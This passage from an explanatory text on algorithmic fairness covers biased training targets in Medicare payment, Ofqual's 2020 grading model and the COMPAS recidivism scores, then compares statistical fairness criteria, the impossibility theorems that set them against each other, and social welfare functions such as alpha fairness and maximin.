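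Neither method made much difference to accuracy. On the records of 4.4 million beneficiaries, the formula explained 12.7% of the variation in spending before the changes and at least 12.6% after them. The average error per person was initially $8,359, mostly because nobody can foresee who will need hospital care next year, and it rose by at most $21. A difference of a few hundred dollars per person hardly shows against errors of that size, so a good overall accuracy score is poor evidence that a formula treats groups alike.

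Constrained regression works only if the groups differ in something the formula includes. In the running example, A and B have identical needs, so a formula that uses need alone pays the same on average for both, and no choice of weights can raise B's payments within a fixed budget. Adding a flat amount for each member of B would work, but the payer would have to know who belongs to B. Medicare's race records are partly estimates, and some are wrong.

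Reitsma and colleagues say that underdiagnosis probably makes their targets too low, because they compared people with the same number of diagnosed conditions. They did not study how insurers would respond, and they leave the choice of targets to public consultation.

Some programmes pay according to where people live, which avoids classifying individuals by race. ACO REACH, a Medicare scheme in which groups of doctors and hospitals take responsibility for the total cost of their patients' care, sets each group a spending benchmark. The Donaghue Foundation's *Seeking a (more) perfect approach to social risk adjustment* (2025) explains that the benchmark can rise by up to $30 a month for a patient in one of the most disadvantaged areas and can fall by $10 for one in a relatively advantaged area. Eligibility for Medicaid (the public insurance for people on low incomes) and for a low-income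 subsidy also affects the benchmark.

An area index misses poor people who live in better-off areas. *Evaluating Policy Changes for Adjusting Payment to Address Health Disparities* (Powell, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2024) shows how changes to the area part of this formula reallocate money. The size of the adjustment is also a policy choice. The Donaghue Foundation article proposes calibrating it to health outcomes such as deaths instead of spending, although deaths are rare enough to make estimation harder.

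### US payment policy in 2026

Medicare Advantage still pays insurers according to predicted spending. In April 2026, CMS dropped a new model it had proposed for 2027. It will keep the 2024 model, built from 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending, according to *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027* in the trade publication Becker's. HFMA, an association of health finance managers, reports that newer data would probably have lowered payments and that CMS could still refit the model in 2028 or later. CMS did decide to exclude most diagnoses that insurers add from chart reviews and don't link to a visit. This limits how much insurers can exaggerate patients' illnesses, but past spending is still the model's target.

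Medicare still adjusts for disadvantage elsewhere, under a different name. In the Shared Savings Program, a larger scheme for groups of doctors and hospitals, CMS (2025) renamed the "health equity benchmark adjustment" the "population adjustment". In July 2026, CMS (2026) proposed loosening the 5% cap on this and other upward adjustments for groups with sicker patients.

### England's exam grades in 2020

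Calibration data can also tie individuals to an institution's past. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the British government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide university places in England. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to grade each pupil and rank the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's model ignored the teachers' grades. It worked out how many of each grade a school should get, then assigned them in rank order.

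The number of grades depended mainly on the school's results in the subject over the previous three years. If Ofqual had earlier exam results for every pupil, the share of a school's pupils who got a particular grade was roughly

C + (q − p),

where C is the share who got it in past years, q is the share that national records would predict from the earlier exam results of this year's pupils, and p is the same prediction for the school's past pupils.

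If 5% of a school's past pupils got an A, national records might put the expected share at 10% for those pupils and 15% for this year's stronger class of 20. The formula then gives 5% + (15% − 10%) = 10%, or two As. A class with the same earlier results would get three As at an average school. This class gets one fewer because the formula carries the school's past shortfall forward to pupils who had no part in it. The third-ranked pupil cannot get an A however good she is, because her own earlier results affect only the total for the class.

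Ofqual used teachers' grades alone for classes of about five or fewer, and combined them with its statistical model for classes of up to about 15, because three years of results from a handful of pupils are too few to predict grades reliably. This was sensible, but it favoured private schools, where small classes are more common, because teachers' grades were more generous on average than the model's. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools and by 2.0 points in state comprehensives, although class size was only one of the reasons.

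Ofqual's model lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' grades. The government abandoned it four days after pupils received their results and let them have the teachers' grade wherever it was higher. The model had kept national results close to those of earlier years, as intended, so a check of national totals would have missed the problem that a check on the strongest pupils in historically weak schools would have exposed.

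### Jobseekers and journeys

Austria's public employment service planned to score jobseekers by their chances of finding work, using a model fitted to the careers of earlier jobseekers. One published version subtracted 0.14 from a woman's score and a further 0.15 if she had caring duties, but made no deduction for men's caring duties. On the model's logarithmic scale, the two deductions together lower a 50% chance of work to about 43%. The figures may describe the labour market correctly, including employers' discrimination against mothers.

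Whether a deduction from a woman's score helped or harmed her depended on how the service used the scores. It planned to concentrate expensive training on people with middling prospects and offer cheaper support to those with the lowest. A deduction could therefore move a woman from the top group to the middle one, which got the most help, or from the middle group to the bottom one, which got less. Austria's data protection authority halted the system in August 2020, before its planned national launch.

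Travel demand models use surveys of the trips people already make to estimate how many they will make in future. Suppose two districts have 1,000 households each. Households make eight trips a day in the first, which has good buses, and five in the second, which has almost none. If a new bus lane would save two minutes on every trip in either district, planners will count 16,000 minutes saved a day in the first and 10,000 in the second. Some of the difference comes from trips to clinics or jobs that people in the second district didn't make because the journey was too hard. Planners can look for these trips by counting the jobs and clinics that residents can reach within, say, 45 minutes, or by asking residents which journeys they wanted to make but didn't.

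### Labels made from past human decisions

For many decisions, including those at the British medical school, the only available record is someone's earlier judgement, and any unfairness in that judgement becomes part of the target.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how much of such a bias a model would inherit. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated these scores as the truth. They then added a bias by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points each, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5. The study therefore shows how a known bias affects a model, not that the officers were biased. The researchers found no significant gap between men's and women's original scores after adjusting for relevant qualifications.

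The first models used text embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the content of a document. The researchers left out gender, but a model could still predict it from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. This means that, given a random man and a random woman, the model would rate the man as more likely to be male 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

To measure inherited bias, the researchers used language models to rewrite each application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns and similar signs. They define a model's bias as the average difference between its scores for the two versions, and derive the formula

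inherited bias = baseline bias + 2b × d.

The researchers added b points to men's labels and subtracted b from women's, creating a gap of 2b. The term d is how much the estimated probability that the applicant is a man rises when the file changes from female to male. If the inputs carry no trace of gender, d is zero and the model inherits none of the gap. With the embeddings, d was 0.91, so the model inherited nearly all of it. The baseline was −0.64, a slight bias against men. With b at 1, the formula gives −0.64 + 2 × 0.91, or about 1.2 points in favour of men. When the researchers simulated admitting the top 20%, women's share of those admitted fell to almost nothing at b = 2.5.

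The baseline bias appeared even though the labels were clean. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant qualifications that were more common among women, so signs of gender served as a proxy for those qualifications. A model's response to gender therefore does not prove that its labels are biased.

Deleting names and pronouns had limited success, because a model could still guess gender from the edited files with an AUC of 81.3%. Rubric features worked better. Working with admissions staff, the researchers listed 396 things that matter in an application, such as grades, courses and work experience, and had a language model score every file on each. Gender was much harder to guess from these features, with an AUC of 61.7%. Models that used them showed almost no bias at any value of b, and admitted the most gender-balanced classes, with the highest original scores,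 of the methods compared.

The embedding models predicted the biased labels more accurately than the rubric models did, but the rubric models predicted the original scores more accurately. A real university would have only the biased labels, so it would choose the wrong model if it chose the one with the smallest error.

The test favours rubrics in some respects. Admissions staff helped write the rubric, and admissions officers' scores served as the truth, so it is unsurprising that the rubric predicted those scores well. The added bias also depended on gender alone. When the researchers instead rewarded economics, business and engineering degrees, which more men hold, the rubric models still admitted more balanced classes than the embedding models, but the quality of the class fell as the reward grew. The rubric includes an applicant's degree subject, so a model can inherit an undue preference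 for certain subjects.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. Here too the bias was artificial. Researchers added gender bias to the human preferences used to train a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. More bias in the preferences led to more stereotyped hiring recommendations with an ordinary reward model, but the recommendations changed little with a rubric-based one.

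### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Lenders have no repayment records for the people they refused. Researchers call this kind of gap the selective labels problem. Employers likewise know how well people performed only if they hired them, and Amsterdam had the same difficulty when it trained a welfare fraud model on its own past investigations.

Suppose a lender had 500 applicants from each of two groups. It accepted 450 from the first, of whom 405 repaid, and 300 from the second, of whom 270 repaid. The recorded repayment rate is 90% for accepted applicants in both groups. If none of the refused applicants would have repaid, the rates for all applicants are 81% and 54%. If all of them would have, the rates are 91% and 94%. The records therefore don't show which group is more likely to repay. Fitting a more elaborate model to the 750 accepted applicants would not narrow these ranges unless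 the lender assumed that refused applicants resemble accepted ones with similar files. That assumption is doubtful if loan officers also relied on an interview that left no record.

The most direct remedy is to accept some people at random. If the lender made loans to 50 randomly chosen applicants from the 200 it had refused in the second group, and 40 repaid, it could estimate that 160 of the 200 would have repaid. The group's overall rate would then be (270 + 160)/500, or 86%, give or take about four points. The drawback is that ten of the loans would go bad. The random tax audits that Elzayn and colleagues used serve the same purpose.

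Random selection is harder to defend when a mistake could lead to someone's death, as in releasing defendants before trial. Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can compare strict judges with lenient ones. The outcomes of defendants whom only lenient judges would release show what would have happened to some of those whom strict judges detained. The comparison provides no evidence about defendants whom every judge would detain.

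### What to check before using the data

A designer can do some of these checks with the existing records. The checks that use an independent measure or random selection usually require new data, and they are the most likely to reveal a gap that the records don't show.

| Check | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Compare predictions with recorded outcomes in each group | Predictions that are too high or too low for a group | Records that understate a group's need |
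| Compare people with the same prediction on an independent measure, such as laboratory results | A target that understates need in one group | The cause of the gap, or need that the second measure also misses |
| Add group or area to the model and see whose predictions fall | A difference in the records that the original model averaged out | Whether the difference reflects less need or less care |
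| Examine people unlike others in their school or district | Predictions that depend too heavily on other people's past | Gaps that affect everyone in a group equally |
| Try to predict group from the model's inputs | Whether the model could reproduce a bias against that group | Whether the labels are biased |
| Change names, pronouns and similar signs in a file | A direct response to those signs | Subtler signs of group, or unfair weights on relevant qualifications |
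| Add a known bias to the labels and refit | How much of that bias the model would inherit | Bias already in the labels, or bias of another form |
| Count missing outcomes in each group and work out the best and worst cases | How uncertain the true rates are | Where in the range the truth lies |
| Select some people at random and record what happens | Outcomes that earlier decisions hid | Errors in the way the outcome is measured |

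## Choosing a statistical fairness criterion

After choosing a target and checking the records, a designer has to decide what equal treatment of groups means in the results. A statistical fairness criterion is a rate that must be the same in every group. Researchers have proposed dozens of them, and most use the same four counts.

The best-known quarrel over which rate to use concerns COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. The company Northpointe, now called Equivant, sold it to American courts. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and looked up who had been arrested for a new offence within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest,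 which gives these counts:

| | Black, low score | Black, higher score | White, low score | White, higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| Rearrested | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

Statisticians call such a table a confusion matrix. Here the system "selects" a defendant by giving them a higher score. Among the Black defendants it selected, the 1,369 who were rearrested are true positives (TP) and the 805 who were not are false positives (FP). Among those it did not select, the 532 who were rearrested are false negatives (FN) and the 990 who were not are true negatives (TN). Each criterion uses ratios of these counts.

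| Criterion | Rate that must match | Black | White | Complaint it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | (TP + FP) / everyone | 58.8% | 34.8% | "It selects more of us" |
| Equal true positive rates | TP / (TP + FN) | 72.0% | 52.3% | "It overlooks more of their reoffenders than ours" |
| Equal false positive rates | FP / (FP + TN) | 44.8% | 23.5% | "It flags more of those of us who stay out of trouble" |
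| Equal false positive share | FP / everyone | 21.8% | 14.2% | "Our community carries more of the mistakes" |
| Equal false discovery rates | FP / (TP + FP) | 37.0% | 40.9% | "When it flags one of us, it is wrong more often" |

Selection is a burden here, so false positives cause the harm. In lending or hiring, selection is a benefit, and the complaint about true positive rates is the serious one because it comes from qualified people the system rejected.

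The false positive rate and the false positive share are easy to confuse. Suppose a welfare office wrongly investigates 10% of the honest claimants in each of two groups of 1,000 claimants. If 900 people in one group are honest and 500 in the other, it wrongly investigates 90 people in the first group and 50 in the second. The groups then have the same false positive rate but different false positive shares. Amsterdam used the share for its welfare fraud model.

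### Calibration, similar people and counterfactuals

Calibration within groups applies to the scores themselves, before anyone sets a cut-off. In every group, 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 should have the outcome. This criterion addresses the complaint that the same score means different things for different people. COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, so researchers test a looser version, which requires people with the same score to be rearrested equally often in each group.

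Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibration does not guarantee equal false discovery rates. Suppose a lender accepts everyone with a repayment score above 0.5. If the accepted people in one group all score 0.6 and those in the other all score 0.9, then 40% of the first and 10% of the second will default, even though the scores are calibrated in both groups.

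Individual fairness drops groups altogether and asks that similar people get similar treatment. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, write the condition as

|g(x₁) − g(x₂)| ≤ L × d(x₁, x₂),

where g is the score, d measures how different two people are, and L limits how fast scores may change as people differ. Somebody has to choose d, and most of the moral argument ends up there. Is an applicant with a gap in employment similar to one without?

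Group criteria can break this condition. Small and colleagues examine a lending rule that equalises both error rates between races with a lottery for applicants with middling credit scores. A White applicant with a credit score of 25 gets the same 50% chance of a loan as one with 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with 24.5 gets no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the applicant with 25.

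Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have got the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Checking this takes more than changing the name on a file, because the person's schooling, address and arrest record might also have been different. The designer needs a causal model of how group membership affects these, and people can reasonably disagree about that model.

### Why the criteria conflict

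Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of selected people who should have been selected, which is one minus the false discovery rate. Take a group with base rate p, true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR. The true positives make up a share p × TPR of the group. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, and these fall on the 1 − p of the group who lack the outcome. So

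FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Suppose a system has a precision of 0.8 and a true positive rate of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people have the outcome. The system selects 375 people, including 300 of those 500, so 75 of the 500 people without the outcome are false positives, a rate of 15%. In the second group, only 200 people have the outcome. The system selects 150 people, including 120 of those 200, so 30 of the 800 people without the outcome are false positives, a rate of 3.75%. A fifth of selections are false positives in both groups, but the first group has a higher false positive rate because it has more selections and fewer people without the outcome.

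The designer could bring the first group's false positive rate down to 3.75% and keep its precision at 0.8, but only by limiting false positives to about 19 and finding just 75 of the 500 people with the outcome. The true positive rate would drop from 60% to 15%.

Chouldechova's theorem follows from the equation. If base rates differ and precision is equal, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. The equation does leave an exception. If the system never selects anyone wrongly, precision is 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, so the false negative rates can match too. (So can the error rates of a useless rule whose every selection is wrong.)

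Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within groups.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who lack the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

If a scoring rule meets all three, then either the available information predicts every outcome with certainty or the base rates are equal.

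The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people who have the outcome. If those people average y and everyone else averages x, then

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

If the average score is y = 0.6 for people who have the outcome, the average for those who don't, x, has to be 0.4 when the base rate is 50% and 0.1 when it is 20%. The same pair of averages can fit two different base rates only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a rule can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

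When base rates differ between groups, statistical parity, meaning equal average scores across whole groups, conflicts with calibration, even if prediction is perfect. It also conflicts with requiring that groups have equal average scores both among people with the outcome and among people without it, unless people with the outcome have the same average score as people without it, as in a lottery.

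Under these theorems, the criteria cannot all hold at once, but it doesn't follow that every gain on one is a loss on another, as people often claim. If better data raised precision in the example from 0.8 to 0.95 in both groups, with the true positive rate still at 0.6, the false positive rates would fall to 3.2% and 0.8%. The gap between them would shrink from 11 percentage points to about 2, and precision would still be equal.

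Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues show in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated system can equalise one kind of error across groups, or one weighted sum of the two kinds. When the model can't be improved, the best way to do this is to withhold information about randomly chosen members of the group with the better predictions. Suppose the average score of people without the outcome is 0.15 in a group with a base rate of 50%, and 0.05 in a group with a base rate of 20%. To equalise these averages, the designer would have to replace the scores of two-thirds of the second group, chosen at random, with that group's overall average of 0.2. The average score of its members who do have the outcome would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and nobody in the first group would be any better off. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to pursue either calibration or equal error rates, rather than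 both.

### Who was right about COMPAS

ProPublica objected to unequal error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a higher score. Among those who were rearrested, White defendants were more likely to have a low score. Northpointe answered that a higher score was about equally reliable for both groups, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants with one were rearrested. Both descriptions are accurate. The recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, and because they differed, equal precision made some gap in error rates unavoidable.

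Chouldechova found that the gap between Black and White defendants persists when only scores of 8 or more count as high, and also among defendants with few earlier arrests. Among people who were not rearrested, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

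Chouldechova also calculated that keeping precision equal while lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White level would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to be rearrested, up from 28%. In at least some cases, she prefers to let precision differ, for instance by using different cut-offs. If COMPAS had made both kinds of error at the same rates for Black defendants as it did for White defendants, its precision would have been about 70% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants. White defendants with higher scores would then have had more reason than Black defendants to complain that their scores were unreliable.

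ProPublica's data contained a mistake that almost nobody noticed for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people scored after 1 April 2014 if they had not been rearrested, because it had less than two years of records on them, but had kept the 998 who had been rearrested. Removing those 998 lowers the base rates to 43% and 30%, and precision to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people who were not rearrested and the correction removes none of them, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Northpointe had used the same files, and its claim of equal precision looks slightly weaker after the correction, with a gap of six points instead of four.

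A harder problem is that courts care about crimes, but these records show only arrests. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 40% and 30%. A model that predicted every arrest correctly would have no recorded errors in either group, yet it would flag 80% of one group's reoffenders and 60% of the other's.

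### What each criterion assumes about the baseline

All the criteria in the COMPAS table except statistical parity use the recorded outcome as the truth about who should be selected. Whether that is reasonable depends on why the recorded outcomes differ between groups.

In *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016), Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian distinguished the quality a decision should depend on, such as ability, from what is measured, such as a test score, and described two opposing assumptions about them. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements reflect the quality fairly well. If so, it makes sense to treat people with similar records alike and accept whatever group totals result. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups barely differ in the quality itself, so a large gap in the measurements must come from the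 way society produced or recorded them. Equal selection rates are then a sensible correction, and treating similar records alike carries the distortion into the decision.

The second worldview is correct if groups A and B have equal need, as first described, but not in the variant where B has greater need. A designer can't tell from cost records alone which case applies.

The two worldviews also leave out a common situation, in which a gap between groups is both real and unjust. If one group has had worse schools, its members may be less prepared for a degree. Statistical parity might then be justified as a remedy, but the case for it would have to include extra teaching for the students admitted under it.

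*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, 2021) sorts fairness criteria by whether a model that predicted the recorded target perfectly would always meet them. Criteria that it would always meet are called bias preserving, because they accept whatever disparity the records contain, and criteria that it could fail are called bias transforming. Equal error rates, equal false positive share, equal false discovery rates and calibration are all bias preserving. In ProPublica's data, a perfect predictor of rearrest in Broward County would have flagged 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants, and it would have met every criterion in the table except statistical parity. Wachter and colleagues want anyone who uses a bias-preserving criterion on records shaped by inequality to justify it.

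As the damp housing example showed, a bias-preserving criterion can direct more help to the group that is worse off by preserving a recorded gap in illness. A bias-transforming criterion does not always help. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups are qualified, and an employer hires 20 from each. It chooses carefully in one group and gets 18 qualified people, then picks at random in the other and gets 10. The employer has achieved statistical parity, but next year's personnel records will show the second group performing worse, and a model fitted to those records will rank its applicants lower.

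### Why asking for calibration changes little

Ordinary training already pushes a model towards calibration within groups. Suppose that among people with a score of 0.6, the outcome occurs in 70% of one group and 50% of the other. Raising the first group's scores and lowering the second's would reduce the prediction error, so training that minimises error will do this if group membership can be inferred well enough from the inputs.

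*The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2019) shows that a model is close to calibrated if its error is close to that of the best possible predictor that knows everyone's group. The average calibration gap is at most a constant times the square root of the difference in error, and for the usual measures of error the constant is no more than about 4. The paper also shows that, when base rates differ between groups and outcomes are uncertain, such a model must violate statistical parity and give people with the same outcome different average scores in different groups. On census data and the Broward County records, ordinary models were nearly calibrated for many groups, even when they had no direct information about group.

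Training does not achieve calibration when the inputs leave out a relevant variable. For example, Medicare's payment formula overpredicts spending for Black and Hispanic beneficiaries because it omits race. A model that is too simple can also be miscalibrated, and the guarantee of calibration is weaker for small groups.

A calibration check can catch such failures, but it is a weak test. A lender that scored every applicant at their group's average repayment rate would pass, despite ignoring everything else about them. The US care management software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, yet it gave sicker Black patients the same scores as healthier White patients.

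### Whether unequal rates are unfair

Philosophers have asked whether any of these rates has much to do with fairness. Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that, of the criteria in the literature, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness. He imagines people randomly assigned to one of two rooms, each holding a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reads each coin and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. This predictor is clearly not unfair to the people in either room.

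Yet the predictor's error rates can differ widely between rooms. Suppose the first room has ten coins with a 90% chance of heads and ten with a 10% chance, while the second has ten at 60% and ten at 40%. On average, each room will produce ten heads and ten tails. The predictor will wrongly call heads for about 10% of the coins that land tails in the first room and 40% in the second. The base rates are equal, so the gap comes only from how predictable the coins are.

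Eleonora Viganò and colleagues replied in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that Hedden's predictor knows each coin's own chance, while real systems judge a person by the records of similar people. This is a good reply because a defendant's risk has to be estimated, and how well a system can do that depends on what data somebody chose to collect about people like them. If the second room's coins looked unpredictable only because nobody had inspected them properly, the people in that room would have grounds for complaint.

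The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends error rates as a measure of fairness on other grounds in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that precision concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness concerns what the judge does. Every cut-off balances harming the innocent against missing the guilty. If that balance differs between groups, it suggests, but doesn't prove, that the system gives their interests different weight. In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants, compared with 0.76 among White defendants. But a single cut-off for everyone tends to produce such a difference whenever one group has more high scores, so the ratio alone can't show that anyone valued the groups differently.

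Robert Long objects that a gap in false positive rates gives no individual a reason to wish they belonged to the other group. COMPAS doesn't use race, so a wrongly flagged Black defendant would have had the same score if he were White and everything else in his file were the same. Long's argument depends heavily on the rest of the file staying the same, but if police stop Black men more often, a White man with the same conduct might have had a shorter file.

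In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen uses Long's argument to challenge calibration. He imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Because of past discrimination, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee judges each applicant correctly 90% of the time, whatever their sex. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 are. An approved man therefore has an 84% chance of being qualified and an approved woman a 27% chance, although the committee's error rates are the same for both sexes. Researchers who sent the committee matching applications under male and female names would find no bias, and an unqualified man would still have had a 10% chance of approval if he had been a woman.

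If calibration were necessary for fairness, the men could complain. They could complain even if the committee gave every man bonus points, as long as approved men were still more likely to be qualified than approved women. Lippert-Rasmussen finds this absurd. He sees no relevant difference between hiring and sentencing, and concludes that a lack of calibration need not be unfair in either when it reflects different base rates. He does not recommend that courts adjust their scores, since courts must also consider preventing crime.

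His example shows why practitioners still want calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that when the same score means different things in different groups, whoever uses the score has an incentive to treat those groups differently. An employer who learned that only 27% of the approved women were qualified might discount the committee's approval of women, which would also hurt the 18 who were qualified.

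## Choosing a welfare function

Statistical criteria compare how often a system selects people, or how often it makes mistakes about them. Like the usual measures of accuracy, they don't account for how much the decision matters to each person. The alternative is to estimate how well off everyone would be after each possible decision, and to rank the results with a social welfare function. Economists use the term *utility* for the number that describes how well off a person is.

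### Three allocations and five rules

Suppose a planner can help two people in one of three ways, giving them utilities of 10 and 2, 7 and 4, or 5 and 5. The planner would choose (10, 2) to maximise the utilitarian sum, which adds the utilities, and (7, 4) to maximise the Nash product, which multiplies them and is named after the mathematician John Nash. Under maximin, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, the planner would choose (5, 5) because only the worst-off person's utility counts.

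| Allocation | Sum | Product | Minimum | Generalised Gini, weights 0.65 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | 12 | 20 | 2 | 4.80 |
| (7, 4) | 11 | 28 | 4 | 5.05 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 25 | 5 | 5.00 |

A single family of functions, called alpha fairness, contains the first three rules. With u for each person's utility, it maximises

Σ u^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ log u when α = 1.

The number α sets how strongly the function favours people who have less. At α = 0 the function is the sum. At α = 1 it ranks allocations as the Nash product does, and as α grows it approaches maximin. In the example, it ranks (10, 2) highest when α is below about 0.4, (7, 4) when α is between about 0.4 and 2.5, and (5, 5) when α is higher.

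The raw scores are hard to interpret, so *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) converts each one into the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it. At α = 2, the allocation (7, 4) is as good as giving both people 5.09, so a planner with that α would give up about 0.8 of the total of 11 to make them equal.

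The generalised Gini function sorts people from worst off to best off and gives each position a weight, with the largest weight for the worst off. The allocation (10, 2) scores highest if the worse-off person's weight is below 0.6, (7, 4) if it is between 0.6 and two-thirds, and (5, 5) if it is higher. These weights depend only on rank, whereas alpha fairness also accounts for the size of the gap: at α = 1, a small gain counts five times as much for someone with 2 as for someone with 10.

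### Properties and units

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a welfare function to have three properties. Efficiency means the score rises when someone gains and nobody loses. Impartiality means swapping two people's outcomes doesn't change the score. Equity means the score rises when a better-off person gives something to a worse-off person, as long as the giver doesn't end up worse off than the receiver.

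The sum does not satisfy equity, since (10, 2) and (9, 3) both score 12. Maximin satisfies efficiency and equity only weakly. It scores (5, 5) and (5, 50) the same, and its score does not change when there is a transfer between two people who are both above the minimum. The Nash product has all three properties as long as every utility is positive, and so does a generalised Gini function whose weights are positive and fall strictly with rank.

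Changing the units of measurement also affects the rules differently. For example, a survey might triple the second person's outcomes by scoring them out of 30 instead of 10, or it might add 10 points to everyone's outcomes.

| Rule | Original choice | Second person's utilities tripled | 10 added to every utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (10, 2) | (5, 5) | (10, 2) |
| Product | (7, 4) | (7, 4) | (10, 2) |
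| Minimum | (5, 5) | (7, 4) | (5, 5) |

The option selected by each rule changes in one of the columns, even though the two people's lives stay the same. To use the sum, a planner has to know how one person's gains compare with the other's. Maximin requires comparing how well off they are, and the product requires a meaningful zero for each of them.

The effect of alpha fairness depends on where utility is set to zero, which is easy to overlook. The function needs positive utilities, and Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024) note in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* that a designer can add a constant to everyone's utility if any are not positive. But the larger the constant, the closer the function comes to a plain sum of utilities. An α of 1 therefore gives little indication of how egalitarian a system is unless its designer also states what a utility of zero means.

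One traditional way to choose a welfare function is to ask what society someone would design without knowing which person in it they would be. *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (2024) sets out the mathematics. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone who had an equal chance of being anybody, and no aversion to risk, would maximise the sum of everyone's welfare. A risk-averse person would prefer a more equal society, and an infinitely risk-averse one would choose maximin.

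*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that Harsanyi's answer permits extreme inequality once people know who they are, and that Rawls's ignores how everyone except the worst off fares. People's taste for risk probably should not decide between the two answers either, because a person might happily gamble with their own prospects and still object to a society in which a few people have almost nothing.

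### Fairness before and after chance

Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney, worth 1 to whoever gets it. Tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so the product of their expected utilities is 0.25. Handing the kidney to one of them without a toss gives a product of 0. The toss therefore scores higher if the planner calculates the product before the coin lands. If the planner calculates it afterwards, one patient has nothing, so the product is 0 and the toss scores no higher than handing the kidney over without one.

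The sum is 1 with or without the toss. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a similar choice to argue against Harsanyi. As *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) recounts, Diamond argued that basic fairness favours the toss, while a utilitarian who weights people equally is indifferent. Bradley and Stefánsson describe the intuition that, if only one patient can have the kidney, it is better that the other had a fair chance of it.

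Lotteries can also make a bad policy look fair. If a coin toss decides which of two villages ten miles apart gets a clinic, the expected distance to it is five miles for each village, the same as if the clinic stood halfway. But after the toss, residents of one village always have to travel ten miles. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) distinguishes two measures, which in this example are the highest expected distance (five miles) and the expected highest distance (ten miles).

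Fairness judged on expected values can differ greatly from fairness on actual values. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) studies allocations of items whose value to each person is uncertain, and calls an allocation envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's share. In one example, an allocation is envy-free on expected values but has less than a 1% chance of being envy-free on actual values. Another allocation is not envy-free on expected values but has a 99% chance of being envy-free on actual values.

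Researchers disagree about whether a system should optimise expected welfare or the welfare of expected outcomes. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) favours expected welfare, which averages the welfare scores of individual runs, because a policy can otherwise count as fair while being unfair every time it runs. Siddique and colleagues favour the welfare of expected outcomes, arguing that expected welfare cannot guarantee fair treatment across the people or goals involved.

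The difference between the two calculations depends largely on how often the decision recurs for the same people. If a coin toss decides which of two taxi drivers gets the better shift on each of 100 days, each will get about 50 good shifts, and the two calculations will give nearly the same result. The results can differ much more for kidney patients, who may get only one toss.

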